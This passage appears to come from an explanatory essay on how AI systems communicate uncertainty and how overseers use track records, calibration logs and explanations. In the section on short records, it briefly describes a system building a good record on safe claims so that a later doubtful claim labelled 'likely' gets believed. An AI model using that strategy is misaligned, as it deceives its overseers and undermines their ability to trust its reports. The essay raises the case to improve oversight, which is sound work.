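With only 25 results, "likely" might mean anything from 70% to 96%, so an engineer who acts above 80% can't be sure whether to act. If 88 of 100 claims had proved true, the range would narrow to between 80% and 93%, and with 352 of 400 it would be 84% to 91%. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many claims. Her starting guess keeps her from overreacting to early results. If the first "likely" claim proves false, her estimate falls from 75% to 68%, not to zero.

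A log corrects only the average, so it can't show which of two claims called "likely" deserves more trust. If all of a system's hedges convey nearly the same confidence, as Liu and Cohan found with GPT-5, the log might have similar figures in every row.

Asking an AI separately for a numerical estimate of its confidence may help. In their puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues first measured an AI system's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its chosen action. Its confidence averaged 97%, but only 53% of its placements were correct. When they instead asked the system how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15. Even then, correct placements received higher confidence than wrong ones only about 65% of the time. An overseer also usually has to ask about uncertainty, since the three models they tested rarely requested clarification.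 When shown the puzzle as images, the models did so on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

### Do people use a record when they have one?

In experiments, people are generally more willing to trust a more accurate machine. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people worked with a machine and learned how often it was right. In one, by Yin and colleagues (2019), people predicted the outcomes of speed dates.

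An AI system's track record also seems to matter more than its stated confidence. Poelitz and colleagues report that when Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested the two together, stated confidence influenced whether people believed the system's answers were correct, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. An honest system with a good record can therefore persuade people more by showing that record than by sounding more confident. However, Jones and colleagues found that a good record also makes the system's next wrong answer more persuasive.

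People may not keep track of an AI's accuracy well on their own. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks with an AI's help, involving grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they gave the same estimate as before.

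It can be reasonable to barely change an estimate of an AI's accuracy after one new result. Someone who thinks an AI is 80% accurate, and gives that opinion as much weight as ten results, should move only to about 82% after one more right answer. Biswas and colleagues also warn that people may have rounded their answers. People who did change their estimate moved it, on average, about as much as the formula prescribes, but this comparison leaves out everyone who should have moved and didn't. A written log is useful either way because it preserves the many small changes that people ignore or round away.

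Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display, see a machine's estimate and then revise their own. After every trial, participants saw the right answer and the error in each estimate. When the machine disagreed with them strongly, some trusted it less and others trusted themselves less. But the most common strategy was to average the two estimates, however far apart they were. An engineer who does this will move the same share of the way towards a system's conclusion whether it is surprising or routine, even if the system's record on surprising conclusions is much better or worse.

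A display could show her the relevant record, for example by adding "true 22 times out of 25" beside the word "likely". None of these experiments tested showing a separate record for each phrase, so the effect is uncertain.

### Explaining why the system is unsure

The rewritten statement also gives a reason for the missing 20%. That reason helps the engineer only if it leads her to something she can check, as the precise descriptions did in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle.

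General explanations have a poorer record. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Schemmer and others in which explanations made people accept more of an AI system's correct recommendations but didn't help them reject incorrect ones. In another, by Bansal and others, explanations could encourage people to accept recommendations without improving their decisions more than a display of the system's confidence did. Both studies tested explanations of the system's recommendations, which give people reasons to agree. Explaining the system's doubts may work differently, because it gives people a reason to look for a mistake.

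The doubt an AI states must also be its real one. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes work on explaining uncertainty in automated fact-checking, Sun (2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: whether people find it understandable, whether it helps them, and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Sun warns that an explanation without the third quality can give people unjustified confidence. If the system names the age of the pumps as its main doubt, but its estimate really depends on a guess about the weather, the engineer will search her repair records, find nothing wrong and trust the conclusion more than she should.

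### When the record is short or comes from easier questions

Overseers often have the least evidence about a system's reliability where they need it most. If the system gives the engineer three conclusions a month and calls one of them "likely", she will need more than two years to collect results for 25 "likely" conclusions, and longer if each takes years to check. The developer may replace the model before then, and the new version may use "likely" differently. She could test the new version on old questions whose answers she knows, but those are often easier questions.

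A system's record on routine claims may not hold for surprising ones. Suppose 88 of 100 claims it called "likely" proved true. Of these 100, 90 were routine claims about things like parts and schedules, and 83 of those were true. The other 10 were surprising conclusions, and only 5 were true. A user who reads "likely" as 88% for the next surprising claim will overestimate the system's record on such claims by 38 points. But 5 out of 10 is consistent with any long-run rate from about 24% to 76%, so the more relevant record is also much less precise. A system could exploit this to get a doubtful claim believed, by building a good record on many safe claims and then calling the doubtful one "likely" too.

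She should therefore also log how surprising she found each claim, and choose some claims to check at random. If she checks only the claims she doubts, she will underestimate how often the system is right overall, while checking only those that are easy to verify may lead her to overestimate its accuracy on the hard ones. She still needs these checks if the system has been trained to state calibrated probabilities, because that training has carried over imperfectly to new kinds of questions.

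### When manner drowns out the number

A confident manner can make people more certain than the evidence warrants, even when the advisor states the right probability. Galef told Greenberg about a colleague of Elon Musk who said that Musk "literally cannot conceive of failing". Yet Musk has often said that he gave Tesla and SpaceX about a 10% chance of success each. Galef considers it fortunate that people can be candid about their odds and still inspire others. But a listener deciding how much to risk needs the number, and even someone who worked with Musk apparently missed it.

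The chief engineer might likewise hear "80%" in a firm recommendation and remember only that the system was sure. The system can reduce this risk by stating every claim in the same tone, so that it doesn't sound surer of the conclusions it is arguing for. It can also ask her what probability she now gives the conclusion and why. If she answers "95%, because you sounded sure", it should remind her that its own figure is 80%, even though her mistake makes her more likely to accept its recommendation.
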